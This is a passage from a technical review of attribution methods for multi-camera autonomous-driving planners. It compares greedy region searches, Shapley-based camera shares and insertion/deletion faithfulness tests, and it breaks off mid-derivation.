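*PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes the search to run in phases, each starting with one full greedy round. The gain of the best region in that round sets two thresholds. PhaseWin shortlists regions whose gains exceed the upper threshold, drops those below the lower one, and leaves the rest for the next phase. It then re-evaluates only a few regions near the top of the shortlist, and ends the phase when their gains become too small.

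The savings depended heavily on the model. With 50 regions on the detector Grounding DINO, PhaseWin cut the average number of model runs from 2,549 to 537, while the insertion score fell from 0.520 to 0.479. On Florence-2, another vision model, it cut runs only from 2,548 to 2,184. Gu and colleagues attribute the difference to how regions combine. Regions tend to be worth more together than separately on Florence-2, but PhaseWin's shortcuts work best when each added region is worth less than the one before.

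A longer version, *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026), added tests on three image classifiers and on Qwen2.5-VL, a model that writes captions. On one version of CLIP, PhaseWin cut the number of runs from 1,736 to 872, and the insertion score fell from 0.824 to 0.799.

*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) focuses on how to start the search. They point out that the best set of k regions may not be the first k in a greedy ranking, because some regions are useful only in combination. Their method CoPAIR merges regions into coarse groups, tests the groups singly and in pairs, and starts a finer search from the best candidate. A second method, TRACE, draws random sets of exactly k regions, keeps the best sets, and makes their regions more likely to appear in the next draw.

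They tested both methods on three image classifiers and on two models that answer questions about images, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and LLaVA-v1.5-7B. For the question-answering models, they looked for the regions that led to a wrong answer, such as "yes" to a question about an object that isn't in the picture. A single TRACE mask corrected 94 per cent of these answers for Qwen and 96 per cent for LLaVA.

None of these tests involved a driving planner. Yang and colleagues applied greedy search to planners in May 2026 and compared their version with EAGLE but not with PhaseWin. It is therefore unknown whether PhaseWin would save as much on UniAD as it does on Grounding DINO, or as little as it does on Florence-2.

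### The two-stage search

Yang and colleagues reduce the number of planner runs by ranking groups of regions before they rank the regions themselves:

1. Merge neighbouring regions into groups.
2. Compute F for each group on its own and put the best group first.
3. Add each remaining group in turn to the groups already ranked, and put the one with the largest marginal gain next. Repeat until every group has a place.
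4. For each group, take all the groups ranked before it as a fixed prefix. These regions count as already chosen and stay in the set throughout the next step.
5. Rank the regions inside the group greedily, each time choosing the region that adds most to the prefix and the group's regions chosen so far.
6. Join the rankings in group order, and give the pixels of each region its marginal gain as their score.

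Steps 1 to 3 are the coarse stage, and steps 4 and 5 the refinement stage. Both use the same score F.

The algorithm can refine the groups in parallel because F depends only on which regions are in a set, not on the order in which they were added. Refining the seventh group, for example, depends on which regions the first six contain. The coarse stage has already determined that, so the seventh group can be refined without waiting for the others.

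The coarse stage also fixes each group's total gain. The gains of the regions inside a group add up to the whole group's gain, so refinement only divides this amount among the regions. If the coarse stage gives a group a gain of half a metre, reordering its regions cannot change that total.

Yang and colleagues justify the grouping by arguing that planners attend first to a few connected parts of a scene, such as a junction or the area around the car ahead, and then to details such as lane boundaries and traffic signals. They cite other driving papers for this claim but don't test it on their three planners. The grouping may still work well, because neighbouring patches often belong to the same object.

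For 300 regions split into 30 groups of ten, the coarse stage needs 30 × 31/2 = 465 evaluations. Ranking the ten regions within one group takes 55, so refining all 30 groups takes 1,650. The total is 2,115, about 21 times fewer than the 45,150 that a full greedy search needs.

Very small groups require many evaluations in the coarse stage, and very large ones require many during refinement. Sixty groups of five would need 2,730 evaluations and twenty groups of fifteen would need 2,610, so ten is close to the best size. In general, the group size that needs the fewest evaluations is roughly the cube root of 2N, where N is the number of regions. With that size, doubling N multiplies the number of evaluations by about 2.5, compared with about 4 for full greedy search.

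### Measured running times

Yang and colleagues timed the two-stage search against EAGLE and RISE on 1,000 randomly chosen moments from the nuScenes validation set. EAGLE is the full greedy search here. Greedy search doesn't guarantee the best ranking, so when they write that EAGLE solves the ranking problem exactly, they can only mean that it carries out every greedy step. RISE hides random sets of regions many times and scores each region by the average result when that region is visible.

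| Planner | Two-stage search (s) | EAGLE (s) | RISE (s) | EAGLE time ÷ two-stage time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | 267.6 | 1,289.4 | 320.0 | 4.8 |
| UniAD | 1,269.8 | 6,360.6 | 1,539.0 | 5.0 |
| GenAD | 173.6 | 658.4 | 203.4 | 3.8 |

The two-stage search was about four to five times faster than EAGLE, not 21 times. Yang and colleagues don't report the number of regions, the group size or the hardware, so the difference can't be fully explained.

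EAGLE's experiments on UniAD may have used far fewer than 300 regions. At 1.8 runs per second, its 6,361 seconds allow about 11,450 runs, enough to rank roughly 106 regions, or 18 per camera. This estimate is rough, because faster hardware or parallel runs would allow more regions. The two-stage search saves less when there are fewer regions. For 100 regions in ten groups of ten, it needs 605 evaluations instead of 5,050, a reduction by a factor of 8.3.

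Group size could account for the rest. For example, if 300 regions were merged only into pairs, the search would need 11,775 evaluations, and the saving would drop to a factor of 3.8.

Running several masked inputs at once can also narrow the gap. The evaluations within a greedy round don't depend on each other, so a large enough machine could run them all at once. Full greedy search would then take 300 sequential rounds. The two-stage search would take 40 if it refined all the groups together (30 for the coarse stage and 10 for refinement), but 330 if it refined them one after another. Yang and colleagues say that refinement can run in parallel, but they don't say whether it did in the timed runs.

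Steps that take a fixed amount of time, such as dividing the images into regions, probably explain little of the gap between a 21-fold saving and the measured savings. To account for the whole gap, they would have to take about 1,020 seconds per moment on UniAD and 150 on GenAD, and there is no obvious reason why dividing the same six images should take seven times longer for UniAD than for GenAD.

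RISE took 17 to 21 per cent longer than the two-stage search, but this difference is harder to interpret because RISE's running time is proportional to the number of random masks. The experimenter chooses that number, and Yang and colleagues don't report theirs. With half as many masks, RISE would have been the fastest of the three, though its scores would have been noisier.

Even the fastest result in the table is far too slow to use in a moving car. In the 174 seconds that one GenAD map takes, a car at 10 metres per second travels more than 1.7 kilometres. More hardware would help only up to a point, because each greedy round needs the previous round's result. Forty rounds on UniAD would take about 22 seconds even if all the runs within each round happened in parallel.

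Yang and colleagues say their method can't yet support real-time monitoring, and suggest gradient-based or hybrid methods as future work. For now, the search is suited to studying recorded drives.

### Testing the (1 − 1/e) guarantee

A well-known theorem from 1978 by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher is often cited in support of greedy search. If a score meets three conditions, the first k items that greedy search picks have a score of at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best score that any k items could reach. The conditions are that the score is:

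- normalised, so the empty set scores zero;
- monotone, so adding an item never lowers the score;
- submodular, so an item never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it. This is also called diminishing returns.

Because the score is monotone, adding all k items of the best set at any step would raise it to at least the best value. By diminishing returns, the separate gains of these items add up to at least the remaining gap, so at least one item would close 1/k or more of that gap. Greedy search takes the largest gain available, so it closes at least that much at every step. After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of its original size, which is less than 1/e, or about 37 per cent. Since the score started at zero, it has reached at least 63 per cent of the best value.

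Yang and colleagues prove that if F meets the three conditions for single regions, it also meets them for groups, because a union of groups is just a larger set of regions. They present this as a result for an ideal score and do not assume that F is submodular. How well the result applies in practice depends on how far the actual F is from that ideal.

F isn't normalised, because the empty set scores −λ_suf D, where D is the distance that the plan moves when every camera is blank. Adding λ_suf D to every score fixes this without changing the gains. F also isn't guaranteed to be monotone, since including some regions, such as a lone pedestrian on a blank background, may lower it, and a constant shift can't prevent that.

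Diminishing returns fail whenever regions matter only together. Suppose a planner must detect both the left and right lane lines to find the middle of its lane, and blanking all the cameras moves the plan by 4 metres. Judged by sufficiency alone, the first line added contributes nothing, and the second contributes the full 4 metres because the first is already there.

Including necessity with equal weights hides the problem in this simple scene, because each line then gains 4 whichever comes first, like the give-way sign and the cyclist. The problem returns when the scene also contains a car ahead that the planner can follow instead of the lines:

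| Regions chosen | Gap when only these remain (m) | Shift when these are removed (m) | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Left line | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Both lines | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car and left line | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| All three | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The right line behaves like the left one, so it adds nothing if it comes first. It adds 4 if it comes after only the left line, which violates diminishing returns, and nothing if it comes last. Greedy search would rank the car first, with a gain of 4. It would then pick one of the lane lines by chance. That line would add 4, and the other would add nothing.

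This isn't a quirk of the example. Gu and colleagues show in the June 2026 version of PhaseWin that a score of this type can be submodular only in the trivial case where every region has a fixed value of its own. For the planner score with both weights set to 1, this follows from the definitions. Exchanging the chosen regions for the remaining ones swaps the two distances in F and so reverses its sign:

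F(V∖S) = −F(S)

Compare the gain of a region v when it joins last with its gain when it joins first:

F(V) − F(V∖{v}) = −F(∅) + F({v}) = F({v}) − F(∅)

A region's gain is the same whether it is added first or last. Under diminishing returns, that gain can only stay the same or fall as the set grows, so each region would add the same amount wherever it came in the ranking. Ranking all the regions would then take only 300 evaluations, one for each region.

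When the weights are unequal, whether the condition holds depends on the planner. The two lane lines violate it if sufficiency has the larger weight, and two camera views of the same car violate it if necessity has the larger weight.

In the earlier paper *Less Is More*, Chen and colleagues claimed to prove that their score was submodular, provided that each added region contributes to the explanation. In LIMA, they instead allow for regions that work better together and regions that lower the score, and they rely on experiments to justify the search.

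Gu and colleagues stress that greedy search can still be effective without the guarantee, and their measurements support this, since full greedy search had the best insertion score on all three classifiers. They replace the old conditions with the assumptions that an image consists of a limited number of blocks and that the first region from each block brings most of that block's value. These new conditions still require a monotone score, and nobody has checked them on a planner.

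A researcher could check for diminishing returns without calculating any extra gains. The coarse stage already recalculates the gain of every unranked group in each round, so the check only requires saving these numbers and counting how often a group's gain rises between rounds.

Even if F met every condition, the guarantee would apply only to the choice of groups. The first five groups, for example, would reach at least 63 per cent of the best score that five groups could reach. The guarantee would not cover how the first fifty regions compare with the best fifty from anywhere in the images.

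The two-stage search can do much worse than full greedy search. Suppose that ten regions each add 1 metre to the score wherever they are ranked, and the other 290 add nothing. After adding the constant, this score is normalised, monotone and submodular. If the ten useful regions are in ten different groups, full greedy search ranks them first to tenth. The two-stage search ranks one useful region, then the nine useless ones from its group, before moving on to the next useful region. Its first ten regions therefore reach only 10 per cent of the best score for ten regions, and the last useful region is ranked 91st.

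### How the search goes wrong

A decisive region can rank low because its neighbours contribute nothing. Suppose a traffic light has a gain of 1.5 metres and is grouped with nine patches of sky that have no gain. Another group has ten patches of road with gains of 0.2 metres each, or 2 metres in total. Full greedy search would rank the traffic light first, but the two-stage search ranks it 11th, after all the road patches. If some of the sky patches have negative gains, the group may rank even lower.

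If the gains don't depend on the order, the traffic light still gets the highest score on the heatmap, and only its rank is wrong. With redundant evidence, the score can be wrong too. Suppose the traffic light, a second light across the junction and the brake lights of the car ahead are each enough to produce the same plan, and blanking everything moves the plan by 4 metres. With equal weights, the first source ranked gains 4, because it restores the plan. The second gains nothing, because the plan is already restored and the third source is still available. The third gains 4, because removing it leaves no source. The traffic light therefore scores zero if its group is ranked second of the three, and 4 otherwise.

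Evidence that is split between groups causes a different error. The left lane line may be mainly in the front-left image and the right one in the front-right image. Because each group contains neighbouring regions, lines in different images will not normally share a group. In the scene with the car ahead, neither line's group gains anything by itself in the first round. After the car, one line's group is credited with the full 4 metres and the other with nothing, so the map wrongly suggests that the planner relies on the car and a single line.

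Testing groups in pairs would detect this, but CoPAIR might miss it. To limit the number of runs, Gu and colleagues test pairs only among the groups with the best individual scores, and the groups with the lane lines score no better alone than no regions at all. With 30 groups, testing all 435 pairs would be feasible. It would roughly double the 465 evaluations of the coarse stage and would show that the two lines together can replace the car.

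The third weakness is that the search never revises the group order. Refinement may reveal that a highly ranked group contains one important region and nine irrelevant ones, but all ten stay ahead of the next group. Full greedy search rescores the remaining regions at each step, so it can take a group's best region and return to the others later. Gu and colleagues attribute much of greedy search's advantage over PhaseWin to this kind of repeated scoring. When an object is split across several regions, greedy search can still pick up the important fragments as more of the scene is added.

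The search could partly fix this with only 465 more evaluations. After refinement, it would take the best region from each of the 30 groups and rank these 30 greedily. In the example with ten useful regions in ten groups, this would put all ten at the top. It wouldn't help if one group contained several decisive regions, because only the best of them would move up.

A more general check is to repeat the whole search with the group boundaries shifted. This doubles the computation but shows which scores depend on where the boundaries fall. Yang and colleagues report no such comparison, nor any test of different group sizes. Without such a comparison, a small difference in score between two regions of a map may reflect the grouping rather than the planner.

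## From region scores to camera shares

The search assigns each region a marginal gain. Summing these gains for each of the six cameras gives a simple comparison, but the totals depend on the method used to convert gains to pixel scores. A camera's total can also differ from the effect of blanking that whole camera.

### Adding up a map by camera

With each region's gain written back to its pixels, Yang and colleagues have six score images, T⁽¹⁾ to T⁽⁶⁾. They drop the signs and add up each image:

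m_c = Σ |T⁽ᶜ⁾(u, v)|

where the sum runs over all pixel positions (u, v) of camera c. The camera share is this total as a fraction of the total for all the cameras:

share_c = m_c / (m₁ + … + m₆)

The method divides each camera's image into regions separately, so every region belongs to exactly one camera. If attribution were spread evenly, each of the six cameras would receive 16.7 per cent.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, condenses the shares into one number:

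Gini = Σ_c Σ_c′ |m_c − m_c′| / (2C Σ_c m_c)

Here C is the number of cameras, and the double sum compares every camera with every other. Suppose the front camera has a share of 60 per cent and the others have 15, 10, 5, 5 and 5. The front camera differs from the other five by 45, 50, 55, 55 and 55 points, or 260 in total. The second camera differs from the four below it by 35 points in total, and the third differs from the last three by 15, which brings the sum to 310. The formula counts each pair twice, so the Gini coefficient is 620 / (2 × 6 × 100), or about 0.52.

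Equal shares give zero. If one camera has the entire share, the result is 1,000 / 1,200, or about 0.83, which is the maximum for six cameras. In general the maximum for C cameras is 1 − 1/C, or about 0.67 for three cameras. Comparing planners with different numbers of cameras therefore requires dividing each result by its maximum.

The coefficient does not depend on which camera has the largest share, so 60 per cent at the back counts the same as 60 per cent at the front. Different patterns can also give the same value. Shares of 40, 40, 10, 5, 5 and 0 per cent also produce 0.52, although two cameras dominate instead of one. Yang and colleagues use the coefficient to predict planning errors, but finding out which cameras a planner relies on requires the six shares.

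### Negative gains and region size

Dropping the signs counts a region that pulls the plan away from the original trajectory as reliance, just like one that brings it closer.

Suppose the gains add up to 8 metres. The regions of the front image contribute 6 and those of the side images 2. In the back image, one region adds 2 metres and another subtracts 2, so its signed total is zero. If we ignore the signs, the back camera accounts for 4 metres out of 12, a share of one third. This share is defensible because the planner responds to both regions, but a reader who takes it to mean support for the plan will overrate the back camera.

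Summing absolute values also counts noise as attribution. If fifty patches of sky have gains of plus or minus 2 centimetres that cancel out, their absolute values still add up to a metre. Reporting each camera's positive and negative totals separately would solve both problems.

If every pixel receives its region's full gain, the region adds its gain multiplied by its area to its camera's total. A 900-pixel pedestrian region with a gain of 3 would add 2,700, and so would a 2,700-pixel patch of road with a gain of 1. If each region's gain were divided among its pixels, the two regions would add 3 and 1. Hiding a large region also tends to move the plan further because it hides more of the image, so giving every pixel the full gain would count size twice.

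Yang and colleagues say they map each region's gain back to its pixel locations, and they don't mention dividing it by the region's area. Taken literally, this means every pixel gets the full gain, but their description is ambiguous.

The effect is probably modest, since SLICO produces patches of similar size. If areas stay within 20 per cent of the average, a true share of 60 per cent could be calculated as anything from 50 to 69 per cent, reaching those extremes only if all the large patches were in one camera and all the small ones in the others. Adding up the gains from the list of regions instead of from pixels avoids the problem.

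### Blanking whole cameras

An experimenter can compare cameras more directly by treating each one as a single region. With six, there are only 2⁶ = 64 combinations of working and blank cameras, so the experimenter can test them all and skip the search.

Let v(S) be the distance recovered by keeping the cameras in S and blanking the rest:

v(S) = D − ‖ŷ(S) − ŷ‖₂

With D again the shift when every camera is blank, v is zero for no cameras and D for all six. Three measures of a camera's importance follow:

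- Removing one camera: v(all) − v(all except c), which is how far the plan moves when only camera c is blank.
- Keeping one camera: v(c alone), which is how much of D the planner recovers from camera c by itself.
- The Shapley value: the average gain from adding camera c, taken over every order in which the six cameras could be switched on.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. *Lidar Line Selection with Spatially-Aware Shapley Value for Cost-Efficient Depth Completion* (2023), which applies it to the scan lines of a laser sensor, gives the formula

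φ_c = Σ_S [v(S ∪ {c}) − v(S)] / (n · B(n − 1, |S|))

where S runs over all sets without camera c, n is the number of cameras, and B(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. With six cameras, switching camera c on first has a weight of 1/6. Adding it to one particular camera has a weight of 1/30, because there are five such cameras.

The six values add up to v(all) − v(none), which is D. *SHAPE* (2022), which uses Shapley values to compare types of input such as images and text, lists this as one of four properties that only Shapley values have together. Two others are that interchangeable players receive equal credit and that a player who never adds anything receives none. *Proactive Multi-Camera Collaboration For 3D Human Pose Estimation* (2023) applied the same averaging to cameras, but for reconstructing human poses rather than for driving.

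A camera's Shapley value is also the same whether it is computed from sufficiency or necessity, because every order of switching cameras on corresponds to a reverse order of switching them off, and the average covers both. The combined score F therefore only multiplies all six values by λ_suf + λ_nec, so the camera shares don't depend on the two weights, which Yang and colleagues don't report.

Computing Shapley values takes around 2ⁿ model runs for n inputs, according to *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025). This is the usual objection to them, and it makes them impractical for 300 regions, but six cameras need only 64 runs, or about 36 seconds per moment at UniAD's speed, compared with about 1,270 for the two-stage region search. Removing each camera in turn and then keeping each one alone takes 14 runs, including the full and blank images, or about 8 seconds. Running all 64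 combinations for the roughly 6,000 validation moments would take about two and a half days on one machine.

Whole-camera blanking can't show what in the image mattered, and it still depends on the filler.

### When two cameras show the same thing

The three measures disagree most when camera views overlap. Overlap also complicates removing evidence from driving images. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), which tests models with three or four camera views, has to mask an object separately in every view where it is visible.

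Suppose a van appears at the right edge of the front image and the left edge of the front-right one. Either view alone is enough to shorten the planned trajectory by 3 metres compared with blank images. Roadworks visible only in the front-left image shorten it by another metre. The other three cameras have no effect. Assume that the whole change is at the last waypoint and that the effects of the van and the roadworks add up, so D is 4 metres.

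| Camera | Removing only this one (m) | Keeping only this one (m) | Shapley value (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Front-right | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Front-left | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Other three | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 7 | 4 |

Removing one camera at a time suggests that only the front-left camera matters. Keeping one camera at a time makes the front and front-right cameras each appear three times as important as the front-left one, and the results add up to 7 metres because the van's effect is counted twice. The Shapley calculation gives the front camera 3 metres in the half of all orders where it comes before the front-right camera and 0 metres in the other half, for an average of 1.5 metres.

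*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) has a similar example, in which a vehicle navigates by road signs that show a direction and a distance. Either piece of information is enough to identify the right action, and the two receive equal credit.

Equal credit is fair, but engineers sometimes need other numbers. An engineer who wants to know whether the car can do without its front camera in this scene needs the zero in the first column. If the concern is mud covering both cameras, the relevant number is the effect of blanking them together, which is 3 metres and isn't in any of the three columns. The 64 runs include that combination, so it makes sense to publish all the results and not just the six averages.

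The greedy ranking, if applied to whole cameras with equal weights, would give gains of 3, 3 and 2 metres here, the same proportions as the Shapley values. The two methods disagree when three sources can replace each other. In the earlier scene with two traffic lights and a set of brake lights, the greedy ranking gave one source no credit, whereas Shapley values would give all three equal credit.

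### What happens to planners when cameras go blank

Few published tests blank individual cameras and report what happens to the plan. The closest is a small robustness check of BridgeAD on nuScenes by Zhang and colleagues. The planner's average distance from the human path was 0.59 metres with all six cameras, 0.68 metres with only the front view, and 2.76 metres with blank images. The collision rates in the same three conditions were 0.09, 0.22 and 1.83 per cent.

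With only the front camera, the planner therefore recovered 96 per cent of the accuracy it lost with blank images. Its collision rate was still more than twice the normal rate, but that difference depends on very few cases, about thirteen moments out of 6,000 compared with about five normally.

The results measure distance from the human driver's path, so they also can't be read as values of v. Two plans can be equally far from that path on opposite sides. If the average distances differ by 0.09 metres, the plans differ by at least that much on average, and possibly by far more. Zhang and colleagues report no figures for the other five cameras.

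Other tests of planners say less about single cameras:

- *BADAS-3.0* (2026) compares two camera set-ups on scenes based on Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme. The planner scored 0.296 with a 75-degree front view and 0.365 with a 150-degree view stitched from three cameras. This suggests that side coverage helps in hazardous scenes, but it doesn't separate left from right.
- *Off the Rails* (2026) found that attacks on the front camera lowered planners' scores by 47 to 74 per cent, against 7 to 51 per cent for the side cameras. These were perturbations designed to cause bad driving, which can do more harm than a blank image.
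- *Lost in Fog* (2026) ran a driving model on 1,996 scenarios under eight conditions, including noise and changes in brightness, but applied each to all the cameras at once.
- Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, set all the top-down features of their planner to zero in simulation. Its driving score fell from 95.30 to 51.66. Those features combine four cameras with LiDAR, so the drop can't be assigned to any one camera.

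Perception research has gone further in testing the loss of cameras. Tests for object detectors include simulated camera blackouts, as in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026), and *SafeMap* (2025) builds road maps when camera views are missing. *M²-Occ* (2026) removes cameras one at a time from models that predict which parts of the surrounding space are occupied. The baseline's overlap with the true occupied space was 23.51 per cent without the back camera, 23.96 per cent without the front one and 29.83 per cent without the front-left one.

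Losing the back camera was thus slightly worse than losing the front. The same may not hold for planning, because the occupancy score counts errors behind the car as well as ahead, whereas a car driving forwards can often ignore much of what is behind it. Camera rankings for planners therefore have to come from tests on planners.

### Why a low share does not make a camera dispensable

A camera share describes a single moment. On a straight road with a car braking ahead, the back camera may get 2 per cent. Half a minute later, the planned trajectory changes lanes while a motorcycle approaches quickly from behind, and the back camera may get 60 per cent.

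Average shares hide how heavily a planner relies on a camera in rare moments. If the back camera has a share of 2 per cent in 95 per cent of moments and 60 per cent in the rest, its average is 4.9 per cent. An engineer who removed it because of that low average would remove the planner's main evidence in one moment out of twenty, probably including some of the most dangerous ones. Reporting shares separately for lane changes, merges and turns would reveal this reliance. *SV-WAM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites these manoeuvres as the reason for using all six cameras, when many similar planners use only the front one.

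A low share can also result from a fault in the planner. *DriveE2E* (2025) shows a simulated case in which the planner VAD competed with another vehicle for a lane and failed to account for a car approaching from the right rear. If a planner doesn't respond to such a car, hiding the car won't change the plan, and the camera that shows it will get little attribution even though the planner should be using that camera.

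Before changing lanes, a planner may use the back camera to check that nobody is coming. If the lane is empty, blanking the camera may leave the plan unchanged, because a blank image doesn't show an approaching car either. The camera would then get a share of zero, even though the planner might abandon the lane change if a car did appear. To find out, an experimenter would have to add a car to the image.

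Even a direct blanking test can understate the effect of a real camera failure unless it continues for several frames. Attribution blanks a camera for one planning step, during which a planner with memory can fall back on stored features. A broken camera stays blank, so the stored information soon runs out.

### Planners that join the images first

Attribution to a camera is less clear-cut when a planner joins the images before encoding them, as S2Planner does. Lu and colleagues later split the jointly encoded features into three bands, one per camera. The front camera's band can still contain information from the front-left camera, even far from the seam, and Lu and colleagues haven't yet measured how this differs from encoding each image separately.

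Wang and colleagues join all six camera images into one strip, ordered front-left, front, front-right, rear-right, rear and rear-left. This puts the front-left and rear-left images at opposite ends, although their cameras are neighbours on the car. Each seam between images also creates an edge that doesn't exist in the real scene.

Masking one camera's pixels still shows how changing them affects the plan, even if part of the effect comes from disturbed features in the other bands. The problem is worse for methods that score features instead of pixels, such as Grad-CAM, because a high score in the front band may reflect something that only the front-left camera recorded.

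An experimenter with access to the network can check for this by blanking one camera and measuring how much the features in the other bands change. If those features barely change, the camera shares mean much the same as they would for a planner that encodes each image separately.

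## Testing whether a map is faithful

Region scores and camera shares both come from a planner's response to masked images. A map built from them is faithful if it marks the inputs that change the planner's output. This is hard to check, because nobody has a list of the evidence UniAD used at a given junction.

Labels drawn by people can't show which image regions a planner relies on, since it may use different evidence than a human driver would. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) therefore proposed two tests, insertion and deletion, that use only the model's own output. Yang and colleagues apply both tests to planners.

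### Insertion and deletion for a trajectory

For a six-camera planner, insertion works like this:

1. Run the planner on the full images and save the trajectory.
2. Blank all six images, run the planner again and record the distance D between the new trajectory and the saved one.
3. Restore the region ranked first, whichever camera it belongs to, and record the distance again.
4. Continue down the ranking until every region is back and the distance is zero.
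5. Convert each distance into a score that is 1 when the two trajectories match and falls towards 0 as they move apart.
6. Plot the score against the fraction of the images restored and calculate the area under the curve.

Insertion starts from blanked images and restores the highest-ranked regions first. If the ranking is good, the first few regions bring the trajectory most of the way back, and the area under the score curve is close to 1. Deletion starts from the full images and blanks the highest-ranked regions first. A good ranking makes the score drop sharply early on, so a smaller area is better.

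A classifier doesn't need step 5, because its output is already a probability. Object detectors need it, and *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) scores the similarity between the original detection and the detector's output on the masked image. A distance in metres has no upper limit, so it needs a conversion too. Yang and colleagues report areas between 0 and 1 but give no formula for turning metres into scores.

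The formula can decide which map wins. Suppose the images have five equal regions, D is 4 metres, and two methods rank the regions differently:

| Regions restored | Distance with ranking A (m) | Distance with ranking B (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

One natural score is 1 − d/D, where D is the blank-image distance. With this formula, ranking A has an area of 0.81 and ranking B has 0.80. Another option is e⁻ᵈ, with d in metres, which drops steeply over the first metre. A then gets 0.64 and B gets 0.73, so B now scores higher even though the planner runs are the same.

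The two formulas also differ when D is small. If blanking every camera moves the plan by only 10 centimetres, the exponential gives the blank images a score of 0.90, so almost any ranking looks excellent on insertion and terrible on deletion. Dividing by D avoids this, but a 5-centimetre wobble in the plan then lowers the score by 0.5. The score also becomes negative if a masked image moves the plan further than the blank ones do, unless the experimenter cuts it off at zero.

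Insertion and deletion also test the planner on different kinds of image. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favors deletion because it starts from the real image and at first stays near it, while insertion starts from a black image, far from anything the model normally processes. The paper also finds that sharp maps tend to do better on deletion, while spread-out maps do better on insertion because they include useful secondary evidence. A method can therefore score well on one test and poorly on the other without either result being wrong.

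### RISE, EAGLE and the results on 1,000 moments

Yang and colleagues ran both tests on the same 1,000 moments that they used to time the two-stage search, EAGLE and RISE.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes a RISE score as the mean prediction when a given pixel is included. Suppose each mask hides half the regions at random and the plan depends on a single car, so the output scores 1 when the car is visible and 0 when it isn't. The car's region gets a RISE score of 1, while a patch of sky gets 0.5 because the car is visible in half of the masks that show the sky. Only differences between RISE scores are informative. With 1,000 masks, the average for a patch of sky has a standard error of about 0.02, so RISE can't reliably separate regions whose effects differ by less than that.

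Petsiuk and colleagues designed RISE with soft-edged masks. They draw a coarse random grid, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image and shift it by a random amount, partly to avoid sharp edges in the masked image. The planner comparison uses the same regions and the same masking operation for all three methods, so its version of RISE presumably hides whole superpixels with hard edges and differs somewhat from the original.

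The comparison uses EAGLE as its upper bound, but a better ranking can exist. In one example from Gu and colleagues, an image-and-language model wrongly answered "yes" to a question about a picture. A conventional search produced a ranking with an insertion score of 0.772, while one that started from a better initial set of regions scored 0.889.

These are the results for the planners, with the half-widths of the 95 per cent intervals:

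| Planner | Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | RISE | 0.652 ± 0.129 | 0.424 ± 0.144 |
| BridgeAD | Two-stage search | 0.769 ± 0.094 | 0.210 ± 0.058 |
| BridgeAD | EAGLE | 0.813 ± 0.026 | 0.151 ± 0.019 |
| UniAD | RISE | 0.735 ± 0.033 | 0.340 ± 0.045 |
| UniAD | Two-stage search | 0.776 ± 0.026 | 0.154 ± 0.031 |
| UniAD | EAGLE | 0.876 ± 0.019 | 0.153 ± 0.026 |
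| GenAD | RISE | 0.594 ± 0.139 | 0.252 ± 0.087 |
| GenAD | Two-stage search | 0.778 ± 0.077 | 0.109 ± 0.030 |
| GenAD | EAGLE | 0.836 ± 0.057 | 0.082 ± 0.042 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that their two-stage search is much closer to EAGLE than to RISE and beats RISE by a wide margin on every planner and measure. This is fair for BridgeAD and GenAD, where the search closes 73 to 84 per cent of the gap between RISE and EAGLE, depending on the planner and the test.

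The UniAD results don't fit the claim. On deletion, the two-stage search scores almost the same as EAGLE. On insertion, it scores 0.041 above RISE and 0.100 below EAGLE, covering only 29 per cent of the gap between them. Its interval, 0.750 to 0.802, overlaps RISE's and lies well below EAGLE's. A third measure, the average score at what Yang and colleagues call high-retention insertion budgets, shows the same pattern. UniAD scores 0.688 with RISE, 0.753 with the two-stage search and 0.900 with EAGLE.

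For all three planners, the insertion intervals of RISE and the two-stage search overlap, but the deletion intervals don't. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference. Because all three methods ran on the same moments, an interval for the difference between two methods would be more informative, but Yang and colleagues don't report one.

Some of these intervals are too wide for scores between 0 and 1. RISE has half-widths of 0.129 and 0.139 on insertion for two of the planners, but 1,000 moments spread over the 150 validation scenes would give a half-width of only about 0.08, even if every moment scored exactly 0 or 1 and all moments from the same scene agreed. Some scores may fall outside the range, as they could with 1 − d/D and no cut-off, or the intervals may measure something other than uncertainty about the average.

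The third measure is also puzzling. If "high retention" means that most of the image is visible, scores there should exceed the average over the whole insertion curve, but in six of the nine cases they are lower. The planned trajectory may approach the full-image trajectory early, move away as more regions appear and return only at the end, or the measure may mean something else. The underlying curves would show which explanation is right.

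Similar insertion scores for two planners, such as UniAD (0.776) and GenAD (0.778), don't show that their maps are equally faithful, because insertion depends on the model as well as the map. A planner that can recover its trajectory from a few regions will get a high insertion score with any competent ranking. In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an image classifier to keep relying on the same parts of a scene after a flip or rotation. Insertion improved by 52.1 per cent and deletion by 62.2 per cent because the classifier had changed.

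### The search optimises the test

The two-stage search and EAGLE both maximise sufficiency and necessity, which are nearly what insertion and deletion measure.

With a few simplifying assumptions, the match is exact. Let the N regions have equal size, set both weights in F to 1, and use the score 1 − d/D. Write S_r for the first r regions in the ranking, k_r for the distance when only S_r is visible, and h_r for the distance when S_r is hidden. Subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area gives

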